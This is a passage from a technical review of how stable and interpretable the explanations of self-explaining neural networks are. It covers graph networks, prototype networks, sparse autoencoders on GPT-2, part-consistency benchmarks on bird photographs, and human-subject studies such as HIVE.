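The seed had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on how much of the molecule the network marked. CAL's average edge score could easily be 58 percent in one run and 88 percent in another. These figures probably understate the differences, because two runs can have the same average and still mark different edges. GSAT ranked the annotated edges highly with almost every seed, yet its average score varied by about 6 points, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about edges that don't matter.

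This fits the cause that Tai and colleagues propose, which is that explanations include redundant edges the network doesn't need. Most of these designs have a conciseness penalty that should prevent this, but it is often too weak. Tai and colleagues attribute this to differences between the graphs in a dataset and to the common practice of choosing the penalty's strength by validation accuracy. If some molecules need twelve bonds for a correct prediction and others only five, a penalty weak enough to allow twelve also allows unneeded bonds in the explanations that need only five. Validation accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a few unneeded bonds may not cause any errors.

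Suppose a molecule has 20 bonds, five of which determine its label, and the penalty allows the network to mark 12. After marking the five important bonds, the network can choose the other seven from the remaining 15 in 6,435 ways. Every choice includes all the evidence, so accuracy should differ little between them, and which one the network learns can depend on the random seed. If two runs choose the seven at random, about 7.5 bonds on average will be marked in one run but not the other, even though both runs mark all five important bonds. If the penalty allowed only five bonds, both runs would mark the same five.

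A stricter penalty can reduce accuracy. Tai and colleagues found that SMGNN's accuracy on BA-2MOTIFS was about 95 to 97 percent under weak penalties, but fell to about 93 percent at a strength of 0.5 and 81 percent at a strength of 1. At the highest strengths, even the scores of the important edges began to depend on changes around them. Tai and colleagues concluded in their 2025 study that redundancy is difficult to eliminate.

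The table only partly supports this account. GAT, which has no conciseness penalty, marked most of each molecule and was the worst at ranking the annotated edges, as we would expect. But GSAT ranked them slightly better than SMGNN did, even though its average edge score was about twice as high, so conciseness isn't all that matters. Redundancy also can't explain every disagreement between seeds, because the one-node explanations in the task with the green and violet nodes can still change from run to run, even though they couldn't be any shorter.

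### Averaging the explanations of several networks

Tai and colleagues propose a simple remedy, the explanation ensemble, which combines the explanations of several independently trained networks. In the example of the 20 bonds, every run marks the five important bonds, but it marks each of the other 15 with a probability of 7/15. If we average the scores of five runs, the important bonds get 1. An unimportant bond gets 1 only if all five runs mark it, which has a probability of about 2 percent. On average, 0.33 unimportant bonds tie with the important ones, compared with seven in a single run.

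This calculation assumes that errors are independent across runs. If a useless bond always appears next to a toxic group, every run might mark it, and averaging won't remove it. Averaging also can't recover evidence that every run leaves out. Suppose three of five networks mark the violet node and two mark the green one. The averaged scores are 0.6 and 0.4, while the red and blue nodes that determine the label still get 0.

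Ensembles can also improve predictions. On BA-2MOTIFS, Tai and colleagues report that combining five networks raised CAL's accuracy from 91.9 to 98.05 percent and SMGNN's from 95.5 to 100 percent. The spread in CAL's accuracy fell from 11.7 to 2.1 points, probably in part because the groups of five were drawn from the same ten networks and so tend to share members.

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation as a single one. A common test of faithfulness also becomes harder to apply, because it feeds an explanation back into the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same, and an ensemble has no single network to feed the combined explanation into. Separating the explanation from any one network undermines the main advantage of a self-explaining design.

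Tai, Zhou and colleagues address both problems in *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs* by training one network to reproduce the ensemble's consensus. The user then has a single network with its own explanations, although someone still has to train the ensemble first. Researchers were using ensembles to make explanations consistent before the work on graph networks, for example in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023). Fine-tuning a network for self-consistency may also help. In a case study by Tai and colleagues, it made the explanations of five independently trained networks more alike.

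### Prototypes that move between runs

Few studies have retrained SENN or ProtoPNet with different random seeds and directly compared the resulting concepts or prototypes. Nauta and Seifert left the question to future work in 2023, and the 2026 study of SENN and malware by Georgiades and colleagues still used a single seed. The clearest figures for prototypes come from networks that classify time series.

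They are part of a benchmark based on the Co-12 properties, a list of twelve qualities of a good explanation whose names all start with "Co":

- Correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity concern the content of the explanation.
- Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation.
- Context, coherence and controllability concern the user.

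Continuity corresponds to input stability, and consistency includes run-to-run stability. Consistency is also meant to hold across architectures, which is hard to achieve when models reach the same answers in different ways.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, turned seven of the properties into automatic scores and added two of their own to create a benchmark called ProtoScore. To measure consistency, they first had to solve a problem that doesn't arise with the edges of a graph. Each training run produces its own latent space, so a prototype's coordinates in one run mean nothing in another. ProtoScore therefore uses the decoder of the other run to turn its prototype back into an ordinary input, such as a heartbeat curve, and encodes that curve with the network under evaluation. It then compares prototypes that belong to the same cluster of data and computes

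consistency = e^(−average distance)

A score of 1 means that the prototypes are identical, and the score approaches 0 as they move apart.

Monke and colleagues tested two prototype methods, MAP and MSP, on electrocardiogram recordings of normal and abnormal heartbeats. They evaluated five models per method, each with four prototypes. The table shows the consistency and continuity scores. Continuity measures whether a recording keeps the same nearest prototype when a little noise is added.

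| Method | Continuity (noisy input) | Consistency (retrained model) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.97–1.00 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.65–0.68 |
| MSP | 0.83–1.00 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.56–0.64 |

The MAP models are almost perfectly stable when the input changes slightly, but their prototypes move considerably after retraining. A user who tested only with noisy inputs or looked only at the total score would miss this, because the total averages nine scores and is higher for MAP despite its lower consistency.

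In the best MAP model, prototypes moved further between runs, on average, than a recording lies from its nearest prototype. ProtoScore calculates consistency from the first distance and confidence from the second, using the same formula. The model's consistency score of 0.46 corresponds to a distance of 0.78, and its confidence score of 0.60 corresponds to a distance of 0.51. The first distance was also larger in the other four MAP models and in two of the five MSP models.

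The consistency scores have two weaknesses. The formula doesn't correct for the overall scale of the latent space, so doubling every coordinate would lower a score of 0.60 to 0.36 without changing anything of substance. The decoder can also distort the comparison, because a poor decoder alters a prototype on its way from one latent space to the other. As validation loss fell, consistency rose from 0.28 for the worst-trained MAP model to 0.46 for the best. This could mean that well-trained models agree more, or that their decoders are better. To check, one could pass a model's prototypes through its own decoder and encoder and measure how far they move without any retraining.

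ProtoScore's method doesn't work for ProtoPNet, which has no decoder. A study of ProtoPNet trained with two different seeds could instead score the same test photographs with the prototypes from both runs, then pair the prototypes by how strongly their scores correlate. It should also check which part of the photograph each prototype matches, because two prototypes of one species could have highly correlated scores just from responding to that species, even if one matches the head and the other the wing.

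### A comparison with sparse autoencoders

The most detailed measurements of this kind are of sparse autoencoders, a post-hoc method. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the internal activations of a trained network, usually a language model, as weighted sums of features from a large dictionary, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each feature means, much as they do for SENN's concepts.

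Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. Each had a dictionary of 16,384 features and used 64 of them at a time. Every run used the same training data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Each feature corresponds to a direction in GPT-2's activation space, which is the same in every run, so they could measure the similarity of two features directly as the cosine of the angle between their directions. They counted a feature as found again in another run if some feature there had a similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

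By this measure, 52 percent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent, and the remaining 38 percent fell in between. The researchers used the matching rule that takes less computation, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same results. A stricter threshold lowers the stable share, and the one they used is fairly lenient, because an even blend of two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each and would still count as a match.

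More training doesn't solve the problem. The unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8 percent, even with ten billion tokens (pieces of text) of training data. The design of the autoencoder made a larger difference:

| Type | Features used at a time | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
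| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among the TopK autoencoders, allowing more features at a time made the features less stable. A weak conciseness penalty in graph networks has a similar effect, since both give each training run more ways to reach a similar result. But the number of features used at a time isn't the only factor, because JumpReLU used more than the largest TopK version, yet explained as much variance and had a third as many unstable features.

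The unstable features mattered less. They were active less often than the stable ones (0.18 percent of the time, compared with 0.44 percent), and removing four times as many of them did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions. Their meanings also tended to be more superficial. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39 percent of the unstable features and 11 percent of the stable ones, and a "phrase" for 4 percent of the unstable features and 32 percent of the stable ones.

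A convincing description doesn't show that a feature is reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, yet features could still score highly on automatic interpretability.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the main directions among one run's unstable features captured the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen when the individual features differ. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane span it, so one run can learn one pair of features and another run a rotated pair that spans the same plane. The pattern they found was similar, but in much larger subspaces.

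To check that rotation within a subspace could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces that different runs learned for them were more alike than expected by chance. This shows that rotation is enough to make features unstable, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The shared subspace for GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension about 60 percent of that of the activation space. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable.

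Autoencoders built from the features that reappeared most often across several runs, then briefly trained further, were more stable than ordinary ones and explained nearly as much variance. Like an explanation ensemble, this method requires training many models to produce one.

### Would built-in concepts behave the same way?

Concepts might change more in a SENN than in the autoencoders, because retraining a SENN changes the whole network, whereas all 96 autoencoders analysed the same copy of GPT-2. They could also change less, because a SENN might have only twelve concepts and has to predict labels as well as reconstruct its input. Those constraints could leave fewer equally good solutions, although the rotation example shows that more than one can remain.

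A fairly small experiment could settle this. Researchers would train the same SENN from many seeds, record the concept values for the same test images, and match the concepts one to one. They would then use linear regression to predict each concept in one run from all the concepts in another. In the rotation example, a concept's best match correlates with it at 0.71 and explains only half of its variance, while the two rotated concepts together explain all of it. If real networks gave similar results, the runs would have learned the same information but divided it up differently. If the regression also predicted poorly, the runs would differ in what they had learned, or at least in a way that no linear mixing could explain.

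The experiment would need more than ten runs. With ten, a concept found in one run has nine chances to reappear. A concept that recurs in 80 percent of runs would appear in all nine about 13 percent of the time, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a perfectly stable one.

Researchers should also remove the unstable concepts and measure how much the predictions change. An autoencoder with 16,384 features can lose some unstable ones without much harm, but a small network may depend heavily on a single concept, as the malware classifier did. If that concept changed from run to run, the main reason listed in the network's explanations would change too. A reproducible subspace wouldn't help the user much, because the explanation lists individual concepts, and "loop minus stroke" is no easier to understand when every run learns some blend of loops and strokes.

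## Scoring learned concepts against annotated human categories

Even a concept that returns in every training run may not correspond to anything people recognise. Some datasets allow an automatic check of this because people have already marked the relevant categories. CUB-200-2011, for example, marks the positions of up to 15 body parts, such as the beak, throat, back and tail, in each photograph of a bird. A program can count how often a prototype lands on the same part. Most prototype networks don't use these annotations in training, so the test is independent of their training.

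### Part consistency and stability under noise

Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark that later papers have adopted. For one prototype and one photograph, it has three steps:

1. The network computes the prototype's similarity to every position in the feature map, and the program enlarges this map to the size of the photograph.
2. The program centres a box of 72 × 72 pixels on the highest value. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the box covers about 10 percent of the area.
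3. It records which of the 15 parts have their marked point inside the box, as a list of zeros and ones.

To measure part consistency, the program averages these lists over all test photographs of the prototype's species. This gives the share of photographs in which the box contains each part. A prototype counts as consistent if its largest share is at least a threshold μ, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.8. The network's score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

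Suppose a species has 20 test photographs. CUB has no label for the whole head, so this example uses the crown instead. If the prototype's box contains the crown in 17 photographs, the beak in 14 and the throat in 9, the shares are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45. The prototype is consistent because the largest share is at least 0.8. It would still pass if the box contained the crown in 16 photographs, but not in 15. The score doesn't depend on where the box was in the three photographs where it missed the crown, and a prototype whose box contained the crown in all 20 would count the same.

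For the stability score, the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each photograph and makes the list again. The two lists must be the same in all 15 entries. If they are for 12 of the 20 photographs, the prototype's stability is 0.6. The network's score is the average over its prototypes. This tests the input stability of where a prototype matches, but not of how strongly it matches. Huang and colleagues also tried noise designed to move the prototypes and report that the results agreed with those for random noise.

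Both scores depend on the size of the box. If the box covered the whole photograph, it would contain every visible part, and every prototype would be perfectly stable. Even a 72-pixel box often contains several parts, and the prototype needs only one of them to reach the threshold. This favours heads, where the beak, forehead, crown, nape, throat and eyes are close together. The box also covers more of the bird if the photograph isn't first cropped to the bird.

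A useless prototype can get a perfect stability score. For example, if a prototype always matches the centre of the image, whatever it shows, noise doesn't move its box or the annotations, so the lists of parts in the box with and without noise always match. A prototype that matches empty sky also scores perfectly if noise moves it to another patch of sky, because both lists contain only zeros. But a good head prototype loses points if its box moves by a few pixels and no longer includes the throat.

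The labels can also be too specific. CUB labels left and right wings separately, and the consistency formula divides by all test photographs, including those in which a part is hidden. If half the birds face left and half face right, a prototype that always activates on the visible wing might score only about 0.5 for each wing and be counted as inconsistent.

Consistency scores also don't detect repeated prototypes. If all ten prototypes of a species match its head, all ten can be consistent, although they give the user only one reason. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) therefore measure "spatial prototype collapse" separately in *OPAL*. If five prototypes of a class have their strongest matches at only two positions, the collapse is 1 − (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. On the bird data, it averaged 1.7 percent for their network and 77.3 percent for a version in which prototypes didn't compete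 for positions. But two neighbouring positions on the same head count as different, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the prototypes match different parts.

### What the networks scored

Huang and colleagues tested their own design, EvalProtoPNet, and five existing ones, two of which this report has not yet described. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift relative to each other, and TesNet gives each class its own region of latent space. The table shows the results with a ResNet-34 backbone and the range of part consistency over five backbones.

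| Network | Part consistency | Stability | Accuracy | Part consistency, five backbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% | 10.0–21.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% | 15.1–31.6% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% | 32.4–48.5% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% | 39.9–61.4% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% | 46.8–63.1% |
| EvalProtoPNet | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% | 56.5–72.0% |

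By this measure, at least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes do not stay on one part, whichever backbone it uses. Huang and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen pictures of prototypes are unreliable evidence. ProtoTree's low scores are harder to interpret because the formula assumes that each prototype belongs to one species. ProtoTree and ProtoPool share prototypes among species, so their scores also depend on which species' photographs the researchers choose for each prototype.

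Carretero and colleagues published a newer comparison in 2026. They followed the same protocol with random noise, but reused results from earlier papers where they could.

| Network | Part consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9% | 58.8% |
| ProtoTree | 16.4% | 23.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| ProtoPool | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% |
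| LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% |

This isn't a fair ranking of designs, because the backbones appear to differ. The figures for ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool come from Huang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-152, while OPAL's scores appear to come from its version with the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny, since the accuracy listed with them matches that version. The backbone can matter a great deal. ProtoPNet's part consistency nearly doubled when Huang and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with ResNet-152. The comparison also leaves out TesNet and EvalProtoPNet, which both scored high in the original benchmark. With ResNet-152, EvalProtoPNet reached a part consistency of 62.1 percent and a stability of 70.8 percent.

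LucidPPN has the highest part consistency in the table, but it was trained with part masks generated by another model. The test is less independent because these masks are close to the answer. PIP-Net is probably highly stable because it was trained on altered patches. Empty lists may also contribute, since Schlinge and colleagues found that PIP-Net's prototypes cover more background than ProtoPNet's.

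Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) came closer to the original conditions in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*. They split each class's final weights in ordinary trained classifiers into three prototypes whose contributions add up exactly to the original score. They used the same five backbones and two measures as Huang and colleagues. With ResNet-34, part consistency was 62.3 percent and stability was 79.5 percent.

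Tan and colleagues compare this with a basic version of EvalProtoPNet, which scored 52.9 and 66.3 percent. The full version had higher part consistency than their method on all five backbones, but lower stability on four of them. The methods also differ in training and in the number of prototypes, since EvalProtoPNet has ten per class. Even so, the result counts against treating these scores as evidence for self-explaining designs, because prototypes extracted after training did better than those of most networks built around prototypes.

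Some scores have similar names but aren't comparable. Schlinge and colleagues adapt part consistency by averaging how often a prototype covers each part, without a threshold. They also draw the box around the highlighted pixels instead of fixing its size. A score of 50 percent under their definition therefore doesn't mean the same as 50 percent in the tables above.

### Do more accurate networks have more consistent prototypes?

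Huang and colleagues found that, for a given backbone, the more accurate designs generally had higher scores. ProtoPNet was also more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes, and its consistency rose during training. Their plausible explanation is that a network will make mistakes if it compares the head in one photograph with the stomach in another. If this pattern held in general, accuracy and interpretability would not conflict.

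Their own results include exceptions. The two backbones that gave ProtoPNet its highest part consistency, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, also gave it its lowest accuracy. With VGG-19, TesNet was the most accurate of the five existing designs but less stable than all the others except ProtoTree. The clearest exception comes from combining networks, which corrects prediction errors without changing any prototype. Five ProtoTrees together reached 87.2 percent accuracy, almost the same as a single EvalProtoPNet with the same type of backbone (87.1 percent), but their part consistency was 16.8 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for EvalProtoPNet.

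Later results further weaken the link between accuracy and the consistency and stability of prototypes. Tan and colleagues' ResNet-34 model and the basic EvalProtoPNet were both 82.3 percent accurate, but they differed by 9.4 points in part consistency and 13.2 in stability. LucidPPN had the most consistent prototypes in the 2026 comparison but was less accurate (81.5 percent) than OPAL (85.6 percent) and PIP-Net (84.3 percent).

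In a more controlled test, Carretero and colleagues removed two parts of OPAL that tie each prototype to a small region. Part consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 percent and stability from 75.9 to 65.1 percent, but accuracy fell only from 85.6 to 85.0 percent, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

Better training can improve both accuracy and part consistency, which would explain the original pattern. But a network can be accurate without consistent prototypes, so measuring accuracy can't replace testing the prototypes.

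### Purity and the choice of images

Purity, the measure from the PIP-Net study, is based on whether a prototype's ten best-matching test patches show the same part. Part consistency instead uses every test photograph of one species, including those the prototype matches poorly.

This difference can change how a prototype scores. A prototype shared by two species might match the head of one and the wing of the other. It passes the consistency test if the program uses photographs of only one species, but its purity is 0.5 if five of its ten best patches come from each species. A prototype that shows an eye in its ten best patches but grass in most other photographs has perfect purity, although its explanation for a typical photograph makes no sense.

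The published results also conflict on which designs are better. ProtoPool had higher part consistency than ProtoPNet on all five backbones tested by Huang and colleagues, but lower purity in the PIP-Net study. Shared prototypes that match different parts in different species would produce this pattern, although training differences between the two studies could also contribute.

Part labels only mark locations on the bird, so neither measure shows whether a prototype responds to the colour, the outline or something else there.

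### A consistency score without part labels

Part annotations are rare. Of the five image datasets in Carretero and colleagues' study, only CUB has them. Even where they exist, they can miss concepts that make sense to people. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from PartImageNet, a dataset with part masks for many kinds of objects. One of the network's concepts responds to ships' masts, which have no label. Another responds to the white stripe on a dog's face, which is smaller than any labelled part. Others respond to grass, helmets and minivan windows.

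FaCT builds sparse autoencoders into an image classifier, so the network computes its prediction from their features instead of using them only for later analysis. To evaluate these concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose the C²-score, which uses features from the DINOv2 vision transformers in place of human labels. The score is computed from a set of images, the strength of each concept in each image, and a heatmap of the pixels that activated it.

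The calculation first gives every pixel a list of DINOv2 features. For each image I, it averages these features using the heatmap as weights, which gives a single list E(I) describing what the concept responded to. It then compares these lists across pairs of different images:

consistency = Σ S(I) · S(J) · cos(E(I), E(J))

Here S(I) is the concept's strength in image I, scaled so that the strengths add up to 1. The sum counts each pair in both orders. Suppose a concept is active in three images with strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first two have a similarity of 0.8, the first and third 0.6, and the last two 0.4, the consistency is

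2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.408

The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus that of a "random" concept, which highlights arbitrary regions. The subtraction corrects for the similarity that images of the same class already have. Across all of ImageNet, the random concept had a consistency of 0.0005, but within single classes it averaged 0.40. A concept used for only one class with a raw consistency of 0.6 therefore scores about 0.2, while a concept shared among classes with a raw consistency of 0.4 scores almost 0.4. Huang and colleagues' scores have no such baseline.

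On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for individual channels of the same type of network. On CUB, the score for the last block of a ResNet-34 rose from 0.32 to 0.58, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The score also agreed reasonably well with human ratings of how interpretable the concepts were, though the researchers didn't design that study to test the score.

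A poor concept can get a high C²-score. If it always highlights both a bird's beak and the branch under its feet, the weighted average blends the two in the same way each time, so the images look consistent. A heatmap that covers the whole bird will also give similar averages, without showing the user which part matters. A clear concept such as "yellow" might score low if DINOv2 represents a yellow bus and a yellow flower very differently. The test needs no part labels because it uses DINOv2 to measure similarity, but the results can differ from a person's judgment.

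Consistency also depends on the number of images. The formula leaves out comparisons of an image with itself, so the weights of the remaining pairs add up to less than 1. Even if every pair is identical, the consistency is only 0.62 in the example with three images and 0.9 with ten equally strong images. A rare concept can therefore score lower than a common one because it has fewer examples.

### Agreement with known factors

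If researchers generate the images, they know every factor that went into them, such as a digit's width and slant, so they can compare concept values with factor values directly, without heatmaps. One common measure, the mutual information gap, takes the share of the information about a factor that each concept contains and subtracts the second-highest share from the highest. If one concept contains 90 percent of the information about width and the next best contains 20 percent, the gap is 0.7. If the information about width is spread equally over two blended concepts, the gap is 0.

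This detects the 45-degree rotations that SENN's training loss can miss, but it can overlook other blends. Suppose one concept carries some information about both width and slant, and no other concept carries any about either. That concept is clearly the most informative about both factors, so both gaps can be well above zero, even though a user can't tell from its value whether the digit is wide or slanted.

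These measures are also less reliable when factors are correlated. If wide digits in a dataset tend to be slanted, even a perfect "width" concept will partly predict slant. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with two impurity scores. Both take learned concept values and true concept labels as input, and lower scores are better.

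The oracle impurity score trains a small helper model for each pair of concepts. The helper tries to predict one true concept from the learned value of another, and the score records how well it ranks positive examples above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It then repeats this using the true labels in place of the learned values, to find out how much the concepts should reveal about each other. For two concepts, the results might be:

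| Helper's task | From learned values | From true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predict "wide" from "wide" | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Predict "slanted" from "wide" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Predict "wide" from "slanted" | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Predict "slanted" from "slanted" | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The score is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, multiplied by 2/k for k concepts. Here it is √(0.05² + 0.30² + 0.05² + 0.05²) × 2/2, or about 0.31. Almost all of it comes from the second row, because the learned value for "wide" predicts slant far better than the correlation between width and slant can explain.

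The niche impurity score is meant to detect information that several learned concepts carry only in combination, which a helper model using one concept at a time can't find. For each true concept, the score sets aside the most closely related learned concepts (its "niche") and tests whether a helper model can predict the true concept from the remaining learned concepts together. It repeats the test for niches of different sizes and combines the results.

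Neither impurity score can detect information about something that has no label. If the value for "wide" also depends on the background colour, which nobody has labelled, the concept can appear perfectly pure. For a network such as SENN, whose concepts have no names, researchers also have to match each concept to a label before they can interpret the result. The controlled data make these tests precise, but good scores on rendered shapes don't guarantee good concepts on photographs.

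### Whether the displayed region drove the score

The tests based on part annotations are also weak because they check the region that the software displays, and the pixels that determine a similarity score can lie elsewhere, as the red-breasted merganser prototype showed. A prototype could therefore pass the consistency test if the software always displayed the head, even if the score depended mainly on the beak or the background.

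Tan and colleagues point out another problem that arises because ProtoPNet and many similar networks use only the highest similarity for the prediction. Suppose a prototype's similarity is 5.0 at the head and 4.9 at the wing. The heatmap highlights both, but the wing adds nothing to the score, so erasing its 4.9 from the similarity map would not change the prediction.

Sacha and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this kind of error, in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. The idea is to change the image outside the displayed region and see whether the prototype's match changes. If the region really drove the score, the match should stay almost the same. The benchmark measures three kinds of change:

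- The location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new regions divided by their combined area. If a 60 × 60 box moves 20 pixels to the side, the overlap is 2,400 pixels and the combined area is 4,800, so the change is 0.5.
- The activation change is the relative change in the similarity score. A drop from 4 to 3 is a change of 25 percent.
- The rank change is how far the prototype moves in the list of best matches. Going from first to fourth place is a change of 3.

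Schlinge and colleagues use a version of the test with faint random noise outside the box. They also measure how far the strongest match moves in the network's feature map, before software turns it into a picture. This helps separate two faults. If the picture moves but the match in the feature map doesn't, the fault is at least partly in the method of drawing the picture. If both move, the network itself depended on pixels outside the box.

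A large change can occur even when the box is right, because some networks are sensitive to any noise. Researchers should therefore also add the same noise inside the box and compare the effects. A small change is not conclusive either, because faint random noise might leave an important background feature intact, such as the blue of a sky.

### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating data for which they know which features should matter. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment by Yeh and colleagues that used images of coloured shapes in which only some shapes determined the label. Because the classifier was almost perfectly accurate, the researchers assumed that it relied on those shapes and checked whether its explanations included them. In another, Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square to images to see whether the prototypes would reveal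 it.

The assumption behind the first kind of check can fail because a network can predict labels accurately using only part of what the researchers planted. In Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' rendered scenes, for example, ProtoPNet learned only one of each class's two shapes. If an explanation omits a shape, the explanation may be incomplete or the network may have ignored the shape. Researchers can distinguish these cases by removing the shape and checking whether the prediction changes.

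For real photographs, Nauta and Seifert recommend a similar test that deletes pixels gradually, starting with those an explanation ranks as most important. The faster the prototype's similarity falls, the better the explanation locates what the network used. When Xu-Darme and colleagues ran this test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, similarity fell faster when they chose pixels by tracing the score back through the network than when they used the original enlarged heatmaps. This supports the suspicion that the usual pictures of prototypes often show the wrong part of the image.

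What to delete from an image depends on the concept. If a prototype represents a car tyre, covering one tyre may have no effect, because the network can match another. Nauta and Seifert therefore advise removing every region that closely matches the prototype, not only the closest match. They also warn that an image with holes is unlike the training images, and that the shape of a hole can reveal the class. For example, the network may still recognise a duck from a black patch with the outline of its head.

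## What people understand from concept and prototype explanations

Part labels and DINOv2 features are only proxies for human judgement. Researchers can also show people the explanations and ask about them, but the results depend heavily on the questions.

### What participants have to do

In the simplest study design, participants give a rating, such as how similar a prototype looks to the matching patch of a new photograph. These ratings are opinions, and someone who finds an explanation convincing may still misunderstand the model. Nauta and Seifert cite a study by Hase and Bansal on text and tabular data, in which people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how well they could work out what the model would do.

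In a naming task, participants look at several examples of a concept and say what they have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues ran this task on concepts from ACE, a post-hoc method that cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. On average, 56 percent of participants used the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it. *Tell me why* (2025) describes a related test of a self-explaining classifier. For each prototype, the researchers drew 50 random images in which it had contributed to the prediction, then measured how many fell into the most common category. Using random images makes this a harder test than using the usual grid of best matches. One prototype showed a bird's breast in all 50 images, and another showed a human in 82 percent of them.

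An intruder task adds one image that doesn't belong to the concept and asks participants to find it. With ACE, 97 to 99 percent of the answers were correct. But when Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, showed people pairs of patches from the same ACE concept, the participants judged only 31 percent of the pairs to be similar. The two studies used different images, but the intruder task may also be easier, because people only need to see that the other images resemble each other more than they resemble the intruder. Nauta and Seifert suspect that the task is too easy, and suggest using intruders that activate the concept weakly instead of not at all.

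A simulation task tests understanding more directly. Participants see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. In the counterfactual version, they also see the output and predict what the model will do after a change to the input. In another task, participants judge whether the model's prediction is right. This is closest to how people would use an explanation in practice, but failure is hard to interpret, because someone who knows nothing about sparrows may understand an explanation perfectly and still not notice that the network has named the wrong species.

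### HIVE

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain predictions with heatmaps, the post-hoc GradCAM and the self-explaining BagNet. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 50 in each study. Few participants knew much about machine learning. The prototype networks classified birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

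In the main task, participants saw a photograph with explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. They were right 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 percent with ProtoTree, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. For these two networks, Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the correct class was always the one the network had predicted.

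ProtoTree's full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot studies. In the final version, participants saw the network's path through the tree up to the last two decisions, then made those two themselves by judging whether each prototype was present. The tree format doesn't seem to explain the low score, since people correctly answered 86.5 percent of the questions about a simple example tree.

In a separate task, Kim and colleagues asked participants which of four classes the network had predicted. They ran this task only for GradCAM and BagNet. On everyday objects from ImageNet, participants identified the predicted class 43 to 48 percent of the time when the network was correct and 33 to 36 percent when it was wrong, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In their review, Nauta and Seifert attribute some of these figures to ProtoTree, which wasn't part of this task.

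The explanations also often made wrong predictions look right. When participants saw a single prediction with its explanation, they found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. An early version of the paper reports that their average confidence in ProtoPNet, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 3.0 when the network was right and 2.4 when it was wrong. For ProtoTree it was 2.8 and 2.7, so the explanations did little to help participants notice errors. Participants still valued the explanations, and said they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

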